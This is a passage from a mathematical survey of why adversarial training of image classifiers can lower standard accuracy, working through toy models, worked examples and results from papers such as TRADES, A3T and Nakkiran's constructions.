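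Few samples make the problem worse because $\gamma$ is then large. In high dimensions a handful of noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and one direction can fit all of them with a wide margin, roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for unit noise. On a new input, that direction contributes only noise. If the test attack has budget $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$, the error for unit noise is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{te}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})}{\gamma}\right).$$

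Setting $\varepsilon_{\text{te}} = 0$ gives the standard error. The table gives the formula's results for 10,000 dimensions, with $r = 12$ and a budget of 4.5 for both adversarial training and the test attack.

| Samples | Standard error, standard training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, standard training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 26.2% | 26.2% | 43.7% |
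| 200 | below 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.7% |

The two middle columns match because both budgets enter the formula in the same way. With 50 samples, adversarial training raises the standard error by 25.7 points and the robust error by 17.5. It makes the predictions slightly less sensitive to the attack, but the increase in standard error outweighs this. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is almost back to zero, while the robust error is still far higher than after standard training.

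Clarysse and colleagues also find that the gap in robust error shrinks again when samples are extremely scarce, because standard training fails to learn the signal too. The calculation above shows that with more than about two samples per noise coordinate, no direction in the noise separates the classes. The max-margin solution therefore uses only the signal at every attack budget below $r/2$, and adversarial training does not lower accuracy.

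A similar effect appeared in photographs of water birds and land birds when the attacker could blur the bird or change its brightness. With 20 training images, increasing the attack strength used in training raised the standard error by more than it reduced the sensitivity to attack. With enough images, adversarial training lowered the robust error.

### Regimes and the sign of the accuracy cost

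In this table, "separable" means that a model in the family can classify every attacked training point correctly. For regression, the corresponding distinction is whether there are fewer samples than coefficients. A negative cost in regression means that adversarial training lowered standard error.

| Problem | Sample size | Separable? | Norm and budget | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, equal noise | $n/d$ below the threshold | Yes | $\ell_2$ | Zero |
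| Gaussian mixture, equal noise | $n/d$ above the threshold | No | $\ell_2$ | Negative |
| Gaussian mixture, signal spread over all coordinates | $n/d$ below the threshold | Yes | $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ | Positive |
| Gaussian mixture, signal spread over all coordinates | $n/d$ above the threshold | No | $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ | Negative at small budgets; can become positive at large ones |
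| Linear regression | Fewer samples than coefficients | Not applicable | $\ell_2$, moderate | Negative |
| Linear regression | Many more samples than coefficients | Not applicable | $\ell_2$ | Positive |
| Manhattan model | Any | Not always | $\ell_\infty$, below $2\mu$ | Zero |
| Manhattan model | Any | Only if no column shows both classes | $\ell_\infty$, between $2\mu$ and 1/2 | Positive, larger with more data |
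| Noiseless signal plus noise coordinates | $n < d-1$ | Yes | Along the signal, below $r/2$ | Positive, larger with a larger budget |
| Noiseless signal plus noise coordinates | More than about $2d$ | Yes | Along the signal, below $r/2$ | Zero |

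## Curved and broken class boundaries

Most of the boundaries so far have been straight lines or hyperplanes. Curvature is another reason adversarial training can move a boundary. Slightly more than half of a small ball centred on a circle lies outside the circle, so a strip along the outside covers more area than an equally wide strip along the inside. Classes may also occupy regions narrower than the attack's perturbation, or have shapes that only a complicated function can separate while keeping its boundary far enough from the data to resist the attack.

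### A disc in a square

This illustration is calculated by hand and is not an experiment. Inputs are distributed uniformly over a 4 by 4 square. Those within distance 1 of the centre are positive and all others are negative, with no label noise. The attacker can move each input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the classifier predicts "positive" inside a centred disc of radius $r$.

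The attack succeeds on positive inputs further than $r-\varepsilon$ from the centre and on negative inputs closer than $r+\varepsilon$. If $r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 1, these inputs fill a ring, and the robust error is

$$\frac{\pi(r+\varepsilon)^2 - \pi(r-\varepsilon)^2}{16} = \frac{2\varepsilon \cdot 2\pi r}{16}.$$

The numerator is the length of the boundary times the width of the strip around it, $2\varepsilon$. Shrinking the disc shortens its boundary and so lowers the robust error, until $r$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. At that radius, no allowed perturbation can move a negative input into the disc, and shrinking the disc further only lets more positive inputs be misclassified.

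| Radius of the classifier's disc | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| 1.0, the Bayes classifier | 0% | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 7.1% | 10.0% |

The robust optimum gives up 3.7 points of standard accuracy to gain 0.8 points of robust accuracy. No classifier of any other shape has a lower robust error. The proof pairs each positive input at radius $s$ between 0.8 and 1 with a negative input in the same direction at radius $\sqrt{s^2+0.36}$. This pairing preserves area, and the two inputs are never more than 0.2 apart. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. Every classifier's robust error is therefore at least the share of all inputs that are positive and lie in that ring, which is 7.1%.

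If the true boundary is a straight line down the middle of the square, the strip has the same area wherever the learned line lies within 0.1 of it. The robust error is 5% for all these lines, so adversarial training cannot lower it by moving the boundary within this range, and robust error alone does not determine which line training selects.

For the disc, a wide enough gap between the classes removes the loss of standard accuracy. If there are no inputs between radius 1 and radius $1+g$, the centred disc with the lowest robust error has radius $1+g-\varepsilon$ for gaps up to $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a gap of 0.1 puts the boundary at radius 1, where the standard error is zero. A gap of 0.2 makes the robust error zero as well.

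### Regions narrower than the attack

The best disc shrinks as the budget grows and disappears at a budget of 0.5. At that budget and above, the classifier with the lowest robust error labels every input negative, and its standard error is 19.6%.

The same thing happens in one dimension. Consider a strip of width $w$ with the other class on both sides. If the classifier keeps the strip, inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each edge, on either side, are open to attack, and these cover a total width of $4\varepsilon$. If it ignores the strip, it misclassifies only the strip itself, which has width $w$. The strip is therefore worth keeping only if $w > 4\varepsilon$. The disc disappears at the same ratio, when its diameter of 2 equals $4\varepsilon$.

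*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips whose width equals the attack budget $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier has a standard error of zero, but an attack can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a standard and robust error of 50%. No classifier has a lower robust error, because each negative input has a positive counterpart a distance $\varepsilon$ to its right. Adversarial training with unlimited data and an unrestricted model would therefore reduce standard accuracy from 100% to 50% here, although the labels contain no noise.

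Zhang and colleagues also split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{std}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The *boundary error* $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the boundary. For the disc, moving the boundary from radius 1 to 0.9 lowers the boundary error from 7.9% to 3.3%. The TRADES training method minimises a smooth version of the sum of natural error and boundary error, with an adjustable weight on the boundary error. In the alternating example, the two extremes of this weight give the Bayes classifier and the constant classifier.

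The radius of the best centred disc changes just as abruptly with the weight on boundary error. It stays at 1 if boundary error counts for less than about 0.83 times the standard error, and drops to 0.9 above that weight. A designer who gave robustness a little less weight than it has in the usual objective would therefore lose no standard accuracy.

### How far the best boundary moves

In the alternating example the strips shrink along with the budget. Morris and colleagues instead fix the distribution and ask how far the best robust boundary can be from the Bayes boundary as the budget gets smaller. They measure the distance between the two positive regions by taking the point of either region that is furthest from the other. Their theorem covers two classes, unlimited data and classifiers of any shape. Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance is at most

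- a constant times $\varepsilon$, if the Bayes boundary is smooth;
- a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, if it may have corners.

For an $\ell_2$ attack, "smooth" means the direction of the boundary changes at a bounded rate. A boundary that is not smooth must still look locally like the graph of a function with limited slope, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp spikes.

The two rates come from a trade-off between the boundary's length and its accuracy. The theorem assumes that class densities are continuous and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Close to that boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so misplacing it slightly adds little standard error. Moving a smooth curved boundary by a distance $D$ lowers robust error in proportion to $\varepsilon D$, because the boundary gets shorter, and raises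 standard error in proportion to $D^2$. The two effects balance when $D$ is of order $\varepsilon$.

Rounding off a corner over a distance $D$ also reduces the error caused by perturbations by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon D$. It raises the standard error by only order $D^3$, because the affected area is of order $D^2$ and the difference between the classes there is of order $D$. The two effects balance at $D \sim \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Morris and colleagues present this calculation as a heuristic argument that the square-root rate cannot be improved.

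Whether a shape counts as "smooth" depends on the attacker's norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, a square with sides parallel to the axes counts as smooth despite its corners. A disc does not, so the theorem guarantees only the square-root rate for it.

The hard-edged disc above lies outside the theorem because its class densities jump at the boundary. A softer version falls within its scope. Let the probability of a positive label fall steadily from 1 at radius 0.5 to 0 at radius 1.5, so that $p(t) = 1.5 - t$ in between. The Bayes boundary is still the circle of radius 1. At the best robust radius, enlarging the disc slightly must expose as many negatives as it protects positives:

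$$(r-\varepsilon)\,p(r-\varepsilon) = (r+\varepsilon)\left[1-p(r+\varepsilon)\right], \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(1-r) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \varepsilon^2.$$

At a budget of 0.1, this gives a radius of 0.936. The boundary moves about two thirds as far as in the hard-edged problem, but the standard error rises by only 0.15 points instead of 3.7. Halving the budget reduces the increase to 0.03 points. Boundary shifts within the same distance bound can therefore lower accuracy by very different amounts, depending on how sharply the label changes at the boundary.

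The new rates improve on an earlier bound by two of the same researchers, which was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ and hardly shrinks with $\varepsilon$ when the dimension $d$ is large. For images, though, the constants matter more than the rates. Even with fixed information about the densities, the constant in the smooth case is proportional to $d$. For CIFAR-10, $d\varepsilon$ is about $3{,}072 \times 0.031 = 95$, while a pixel value can change by at most 1. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the theorem does not limit how far the boundary moves on such images.

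### Accurate simple classifiers, robust complex ones

The theorem allows classifiers of any shape. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows what can happen when the classifier's shape is restricted. In the paper's first construction, each of $n$ coordinates equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget is 1/2.

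With $n = 40{,}000$, the sum of the coordinates has mean $800y$ and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign matches $y$ 99.997% of the time. The attacker can shift the sum by 20,000, which makes this linear classifier useless. But a coordinate equal to 1 can fall only to 0.5, so a classifier that rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $-1$ and $1$ before adding them undoes the attack, and its robust accuracy is also 99.997%.

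No linear classifier can do this. For those that add up a chosen subset of coordinates, Nakkiran proves that

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \geq 1$$

for a constant $\gamma$ that depends on the budget. His proof takes the mean of $y x_i$ to be 0.01, but $0.51 - 0.49$ is 0.02. With that corrected, $\gamma$ is about 0.16 at a budget of 1/2, and a classifier with 1% standard error has a robust accuracy of at most 48%. Using fewer coordinates makes the classifier less accurate and less fragile. With only one coordinate, both accuracies are 51%.

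In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an attacked input looks like an ordinary one from the other class. In Nakkiran's task, the coordinates take only two values, far enough apart that the original input can be recovered from the attacked one. The attack therefore removes no information about the class, and accuracy falls only because the classifier must be linear.

Nakkiran's second construction shows that robustness can require much more than a small addition like rounding. The input contains a string $z$ of random bits and one extra coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the label, 0 or 1. Reading the extra coordinate gives perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can replace it with the value for the other label. The attacker can't flip the bits, because their two values are too far apart, so a classifier that reads $z$ and computes $g$ is robust.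 But if $g$ is a typical random function, computing it takes time exponential in the number of bits. Any faster classifier has a robust error of nearly 50% or more, and it can get that low only by ignoring the extra coordinate, which raises its standard error to about 50% too.

Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that is merely too hard for networks of a given size. It is unknown whether image labels have this property. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on digits, the networks gave every image the same label, which fits Nakkiran's hypothesis. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that robustness to most attacks also tended to rise with model complexity, although one attack that does not use gradients was an exception. This result concerns robust accuracy, and does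 not show whether more complex models would recover the lost standard accuracy.

A sufficiently rich model also has to learn the function from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a family of problems much like the second construction, with one coordinate whose sign is always the label and a hypercube on which every binary function is allowed. Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy. But when any function is possible, the label at one corner of the hypercube does not help predict the label at another. With 30 binary coordinates, a learner that cannot rely on the coordinate that matches the label in sign would have to see most of the roughly one billion corners.

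Adversarial training can also fail on a much simpler pattern, in which slabs of two classes alternate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports 50% standard accuracy after adversarial training on such data, at perturbation budgets where robustness required both the simpler and the more complex features.

### Classes with a gap between them

If no two inputs from different classes are close together, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution *$r$-separated* if inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier finds the closest input that any class can produce and returns that class's label. An attack with a budget below $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays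 correct, and standard and robust accuracy are both 100%.

This classifier can be built from a function that changes slowly near the data. Dividing each distance by $r$ gives scores that change by at most $1/r$ per unit of movement in the input. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that robustness requires smoothness around the inputs, and that this smoothness need not reduce accuracy.

They then measured the separation in four image datasets, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The table combines their measurements with the standard accuracies of the networks they trained. For MNIST, it uses the smaller of two networks.

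| Dataset | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Distance divided by $2\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 93.8% | 83.5% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 95.9% | 91.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 93.5% | 90.3% |

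The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images. These three were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four datasets.

Every ratio in the fourth column is above 1, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists for these samples. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict in image classification. They acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole distributions and that they measured only samples, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter.

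That step is much weaker than it looks, because in high dimensions almost any sample is well separated. In the 900-feature version of Tsipras and colleagues' task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust at a budget of 0.2. Yet by a rough calculation, the closest pair from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 inputs would typically be a little over 3 apart, because two inputs with 900 noisy coordinates nearly always differ by a large amount in at least one. That distance is about eight times the required 0.4, a wider margin than CIFAR-10 has. Yang and colleagues correctly object that this distribution is not $r$-separated, since Gaussian noise is unbounded, but their measurement would not have detected the lack of separation.

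The separation between classes also doesn't predict how much accuracy is lost. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same ratio of separation to perturbation budget, but adversarial training lowers accuracy by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on MNIST. Restricted ImageNet has by far the highest ratio and still loses about 3 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of standard accuracy to training methods that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classifies 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, a gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 points after standard training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the adversarially trained network's test accuracy to 85.2% and barely changed the standard network's. On SVHN, a version of robust self-training that used only labelled data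 reached 95.2% with dropout, compared with 96.7% for standard training with dropout. Part of the loss therefore depends on the training method, but it is still unknown whether better methods could remove all of it.

Several of these results seem to contradict each other because they start from different assumptions. Yang and colleagues' guarantee requires separated classes, so it does not apply to Zhang and colleagues' alternating strips, which touch. Morris and colleagues let the classes overlap near the boundary and find a drop in accuracy that shrinks with the perturbation budget. If there were a gap between the classes, the drop would be exactly zero. Nakkiran's second construction does satisfy the separation condition, since inputs with different labels differ in at least one bit. Yang and colleagues' proof therefore shows that the nearest-class classifier exists for this construction,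 but Nakkiran proves that computing it takes exponential time.

The disagreement is over whether a classifier for photographs can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran and Yang et al. hold that such a classifier exists, while Tsipras et al. doubt it. Nakkiran bases this view on the example of human vision. The measured separations are weaker evidence because they cannot be used to tell images apart from the Gaussian task.

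### Boundaries that move further than necessary

In the disc example, the boundary has to move to lower the robust error. Adversarial training can also push a boundary further than robustness requires. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases a deep network's margin, the distance from an input to the boundary, more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions. They attribute the loss of standard accuracy to this excess. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the same explanation.

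With a gap of 0.2 around the disc, for instance, a boundary at radius 1.1 is already fully robust. A boundary at 1.25 gives the positive inputs no extra protection against the allowed attacks and misclassifies the negatives just beyond the gap. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli add deliberately mislabelled examples during training to counteract the excess margin. They report notably higher standard accuracy with no loss of robustness.

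In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) propose that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy through the way it treats inputs the model already misclassifies. The worst perturbation moves a correctly classified input towards the class boundary, but it moves a misclassified input deeper into the other class's region. Fitting the perturbed copy of a misclassified input therefore requires a much larger change to the boundary than fitting the original.

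Suppose a linear classifier answers $+1$ when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and the input $(0.4, 0.4)$ has the label $+1$. The sum is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, so the classifier misclassifies the input. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, ordinary adversarial training moves the input to $(0.3, 0.3)$, where the sum is 0.4 too low. A3T computes the perturbation from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it moves the input to $(0.5, 0.5)$, on the boundary. Training still uses the true label, but the classifier now needs only a small correction. When the classifier is already correct, the two methods perturb the input in the same way.

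Altinisik and colleagues tested this on two interlocking crescents of points, projected into 100 dimensions. They trained a small network on 16 points per class, with 100 rounds of standard training followed by 300 of adversarial training. After the standard training, the network misclassified one of the 32 training points. Ordinary adversarial training placed the perturbed copies of that point among points of the other class, while A3T placed them between the point and the boundary. Over 50 runs with different training points, A3T reached 83.6% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points more than ordinary adversarial training. Altinisik and colleagues give no comparable test accuracy for standard training, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the accuracy loss this mechanism explains.

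On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy is 95.9% after standard training, 87.1% after ordinary adversarial training and 89.0% with A3T, so A3T recovers roughly a fifth of the loss. Some of the comparison figures come from other researchers' models, which may have been trained with different settings. The mechanism also has limited scope late in training, when an adversarially trained network classifies nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly.

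A3T also would not remove a drop in standard accuracy caused by curvature. With the error rate as the loss and unlimited data, its objective on the original disc problem is still lower at radius 0.9 than at radius 1. The smaller disc misclassifies the positive inputs between those radii, but they are close enough to its boundary for A3T to move them back inside, so they add no loss.

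## Which signals a neural network learns under adversarial training

The weights of a linear model show how much it uses each signal direction. A neural network has no single weight for a direction, so researchers measure the input's *margin* in that direction, which is how far the input must move along it before the network's prediction changes. The network relies on directions with short margins and ignores those with very long ones.

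Data may contain several signals that can each predict the label. Adversarial training can make a network switch from one to another. The switch lowers standard accuracy if the new signal is less reliable or the network fails to learn it.

### One signal direction among 100

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) first measures margins on data with one known signal. Each input has 100 coordinates. The first is $x_1 = sy$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $s$ is the feature size, and the other 99 are Gaussian noise with variance 1. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so the signal does not line up with any single input value.

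With $s = 5$ and 10,000 training inputs, a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons classified every test input correctly after standard training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer on each of 1,000 inputs, restricting each search to certain directions. They repeated the test with logistic regression, a linear classifier.

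| Directions the perturbation may use | Median margin, neural network | Median margin, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The signal direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 nuisance directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three random nuisance directions | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| Three random directions in the whole space | 27.9 | 12.1 |

To change the network's answer, a perturbation along the nuisance directions has to be longer than the noise in a typical input, which has a length of about 10. The nuisance margins are finite because the noise in a limited sample correlates slightly with the labels by chance. This happens even with logistic regression. The last row shows a limit of the method. Random directions usually contain a little of the signal, which hides the difference between signal and nuisance.

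The signal margin of 2.50 does not fit the printed definition of the data. If the classes lie at $+5$ and $-5$, a boundary halfway between them is 5 away from each. The network is not the cause, because the logistic regression has the same mismatch. Its boundary is flat, so the distances from the two class positions must add up to the gap between them, and an average distance of 2.5 means that the gap is 5, not 10. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore probably used $x_1 = sy/2$, which makes $s$ the distance between the classes. The comparison between directions is the same either way.

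### A small linear signal and a large alternating one

In the second design, two signals each predict the label perfectly. The first coordinate is again $sy$, with a small $s$. The second coordinate alternates between the classes: positive inputs lie at $-60, -40, \dots, 40$ and negative ones at $-50, -30, \dots, 50$. The other 98 coordinates are noise. One flat boundary can separate the classes along the first coordinate, but it passes very close to the inputs. Separating them along the second takes eleven boundaries, but each can be 5 away from the nearest inputs.

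Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same kind of network on versions of this dataset with different values of $s$. When $s$ was below 0.2, the network used the alternating signal and almost ignored the linear one. Above 0.5, it separated the classes with the linear signal alone. Different random seeds gave the same result, and test accuracy was always 100%.

Moving the training inputs by a few tenths of a unit therefore changed which signal the network used and made it much less robust. At $s = 1$, the margin along the linear signal is at most 1, compared with about 5 for the alternating pattern that the network no longer used.

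These networks all had standard training, on data that the researchers had shifted when they constructed it. The experiment shows a change in which signal the networks learn, but no loss of accuracy. It is relevant to adversarial training because an attacker also shifts the training inputs. At $s = 1$, a budget of 1 can erase the linear signal, while erasing the alternating signal takes a budget of at least 5. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists at budgets between 1 and 5, but the experiment does not show whether adversarial training would find it.

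Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to put all inputs of a class into one connected region, joined by straight paths if possible. A larger $s$ makes such paths easier to find. They say it is unclear whether this is the only cause of the sudden switch. Below 0.5, a small penalty on the weights stopped the network from learning at all, with a final training accuracy of 50%, instead of leading it to the linear solution.

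*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* uses similar data, with linear and multi-slab signals, and argues that networks rely on fragile features because they are biased toward simple ones. In the second design, that bias holds only when the simple signal is large enough. Switching to a more complex signal lowers accuracy only if the network fails to learn that signal, in which case accuracy can fall to chance, as it did with the multi-slab data.

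### Frequencies in images

Nobody knows the signal directions in photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, with broad shapes at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, networks with standard training had short margins at low frequencies and long margins at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which suggests that the networks used signals at all frequencies.

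Two changes to the data support this reading. Swapping the low and high frequencies in every image roughly reversed the margins on MNIST and ImageNet, so the pattern comes mostly from the data rather than the network's design. Removing the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images made the network insensitive to high-frequency perturbations.

Adversarial training increased the margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets, but the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this mismatch to the second synthetic design, where moving inputs along the linear signal changed the margin along the alternating signal. They conclude that adversarial training keeps the network from learning some high-frequency signals.

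Their CIFAR-10 results give a rough idea of how much this could lower accuracy. The adversarial training used an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The third column gives accuracy on ordinary test images after standard training on images without high frequencies, and the last two columns are for images with swapped frequencies.

| Network | Standard training | Standard training without high frequencies | Adversarial training | Standard training, swapped | Adversarial training, swapped |
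|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 85.2% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 82.2% | 88.7% | 73.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 91.2% | 78.3% |

Networks trained without high frequencies lost between 3.4 and 4.6 points of standard accuracy. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by between 7.9 and 15.6 points, so removing the high frequencies would explain only about a quarter to a little over half of that loss, depending on the network.

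Swapping the frequencies in the images is reversible and preserves all distances, and the researchers transformed the allowed perturbations in the same way. Every classifier for the original images therefore has a counterpart for the swapped images with the same standard and robust accuracy, so any conflict between the two objectives is the same for both sets of images. Yet adversarial training lowers ResNet-18's standard accuracy by 15.0 points on the swapped images, compared with 7.9 points on the originals. The extra loss must come from how this network learns from a finite sample. For VGG-19 the drop hardly changes, and the researchers did not tune the training settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

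Perturbing only a few training images can also change the boundary without lowering accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 90% test accuracy, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarially perturbed copies, and continued training. Test accuracy was still 90% afterward, but the margins of those 100 images had grown greatly in the direction of the original perturbations. The margins of 1,000 unmodified images did not change as dramatically.

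### Strong sparse features and weak dense ones

The experiments above show which signal a network ends up using, but not how the network learns to use it. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, follow the weights of a two-layer convolutional network step by step during training. Each input consists of patches, like the small regions of an image. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class that the attacker cannot erase, while many others contain a weak feature that the attacker can. All patches also contain noise.

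The simulation has two classes and 16 patches. One patch contains the robust feature with strength 2, and the other 15 contain the fragile feature with strength 1. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 1.2.

Early in training the weights are small, and the network's activation function is cubic for small inputs. The weight on a feature therefore grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current value times the sum of the cubed strengths of the feature's patches. This sum is $2^3 = 8$ for the robust feature and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$ for the fragile one. The fragile feature's weight grows faster, and its lead widens because larger weights grow more quickly. Once the network fits the training data well, the gradient is close to zero, and the robust feature's weight stops growing while it is still small.

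Adversarial training has two phases:

1. At first it resembles standard training. The attack takes one step along the gradient, and with small weights the gradient is too small for the step to change much. The network mainly learns the fragile feature.
2. As the fragile feature's weight grows, so does the attack step. When the step is large enough to cancel the fragile feature, that feature stops growing. The robust feature still has a strength of at least $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$ after the attack, so it continues to grow and eventually dominates.

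In the simulation, the second phase began after about 150 passes through the training data. By then the network had perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Robust accuracy began to rise during this phase.

The first phase probably depends on the type of attack. Li and Li's attack step is proportional to the gradient, so it starts very small. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can use the full perturbation budget from the start. The fragile feature might then never dominate.

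Either feature is enough to classify ordinary inputs almost perfectly, so adversarial training should not lower standard accuracy in this model in the limit of large dimension. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so relying on it alone lowers accuracy.

Li and Li also claim that the adversarially trained network resists every perturbation within the budget. This appears to be wrong. An attacker can add the robust feature of another class, with strength 1.2, to all 16 patches. If the network uses only robust features, with equal weights, the wrong class gets a score proportional to $16 \times 1.2^3 = 27.6$ where the activation is cubic, compared with at most 8 for the right class. Where the activation is linear, the scores are 19.2 and 2. The same problem arises under the theorem's general assumptions, because there are so many weak patches. The attack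 used in training only lowers the score of the true class, so it does not produce this perturbation. Their account of how the fragile feature stops growing does not depend on the claim.

Li and Li also tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They created "robust" and "non-robust" versions of the images and found that adversarially trained networks learned mainly from the robust versions and standard networks mainly from the non-robust ones. However, they created the robust versions by matching the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, and the non-robust versions by matching that of a standard one, so some of the agreement with the idea comes from how the images were made.

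### Memorising the training points

A network can also fit its adversarial training data without switching to a robust signal. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) studies networks that do well on ordinary test inputs and attacked training inputs, but badly on attacked test inputs. Li and Li consider $N$ training points in $D$ dimensions, with the two classes separated, and assume that some network of moderate size classifies ordinary inputs accurately.

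They prove that a constant multiple of $ND$ additional parameters is enough to produce this pattern. The network can keep the accurate classifier and memorise the correct answer in a small region around each training point. In high dimensions, new inputs rarely fall inside these regions, so standard accuracy hardly changes, but new inputs get no protection. CIFAR-10 has $N = 50{,}000$ training images with $D = 3{,}072$ pixel values each, so $ND$ is about 154 million.

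A classifier that is robust everywhere may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the dimension, as in Nakkiran's second construction. Memorising the training data then takes far fewer parameters than learning a robust signal. Li and Li also prove that, on one kind of structured data, a two-layer convolutional network goes through three stages of adversarial training and ends up memorising.

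This explains why robust accuracy in Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results was perfect on the training set but not on the test set. It does not explain why standard accuracy also fell, because a network that changed its original classifier only in small regions around the training points would keep almost all of its standard accuracy. Adversarial training must also have changed the network's predictions further from those points.

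### Signal strength and sample size in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight each patch. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version with one attention layer and a fixed linear layer. In each example in their data, one patch is exactly the signal vector $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, depending on the class, and the others are Gaussian noise. The two signal vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

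The result depends on the number of training inputs $N$ and the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the $d$ directions. If $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ is above some constant and the attack budget is small, the adversarially trained network fits its training data almost perfectly and has a standard error of at most

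$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\right) = \exp\left(-C\,\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The attack budget does not appear in this bound. Fitting the noisy training data perfectly is therefore harmless here, which is what "benign overfitting" means.

With a larger perturbation budget, attention gives all patches nearly equal weight instead of learning to pick out the signal patch, so the network behaves like a linear model. The same bound on standard error still holds, but $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ must be of the order of one divided by the target training loss. For a target of 0.01, that is about 100 times what the smaller budget requires, up to constants. A training set that is large enough for a weak attack could therefore be too small for a stronger one. However, these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem does not prove that accuracy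 would fall.

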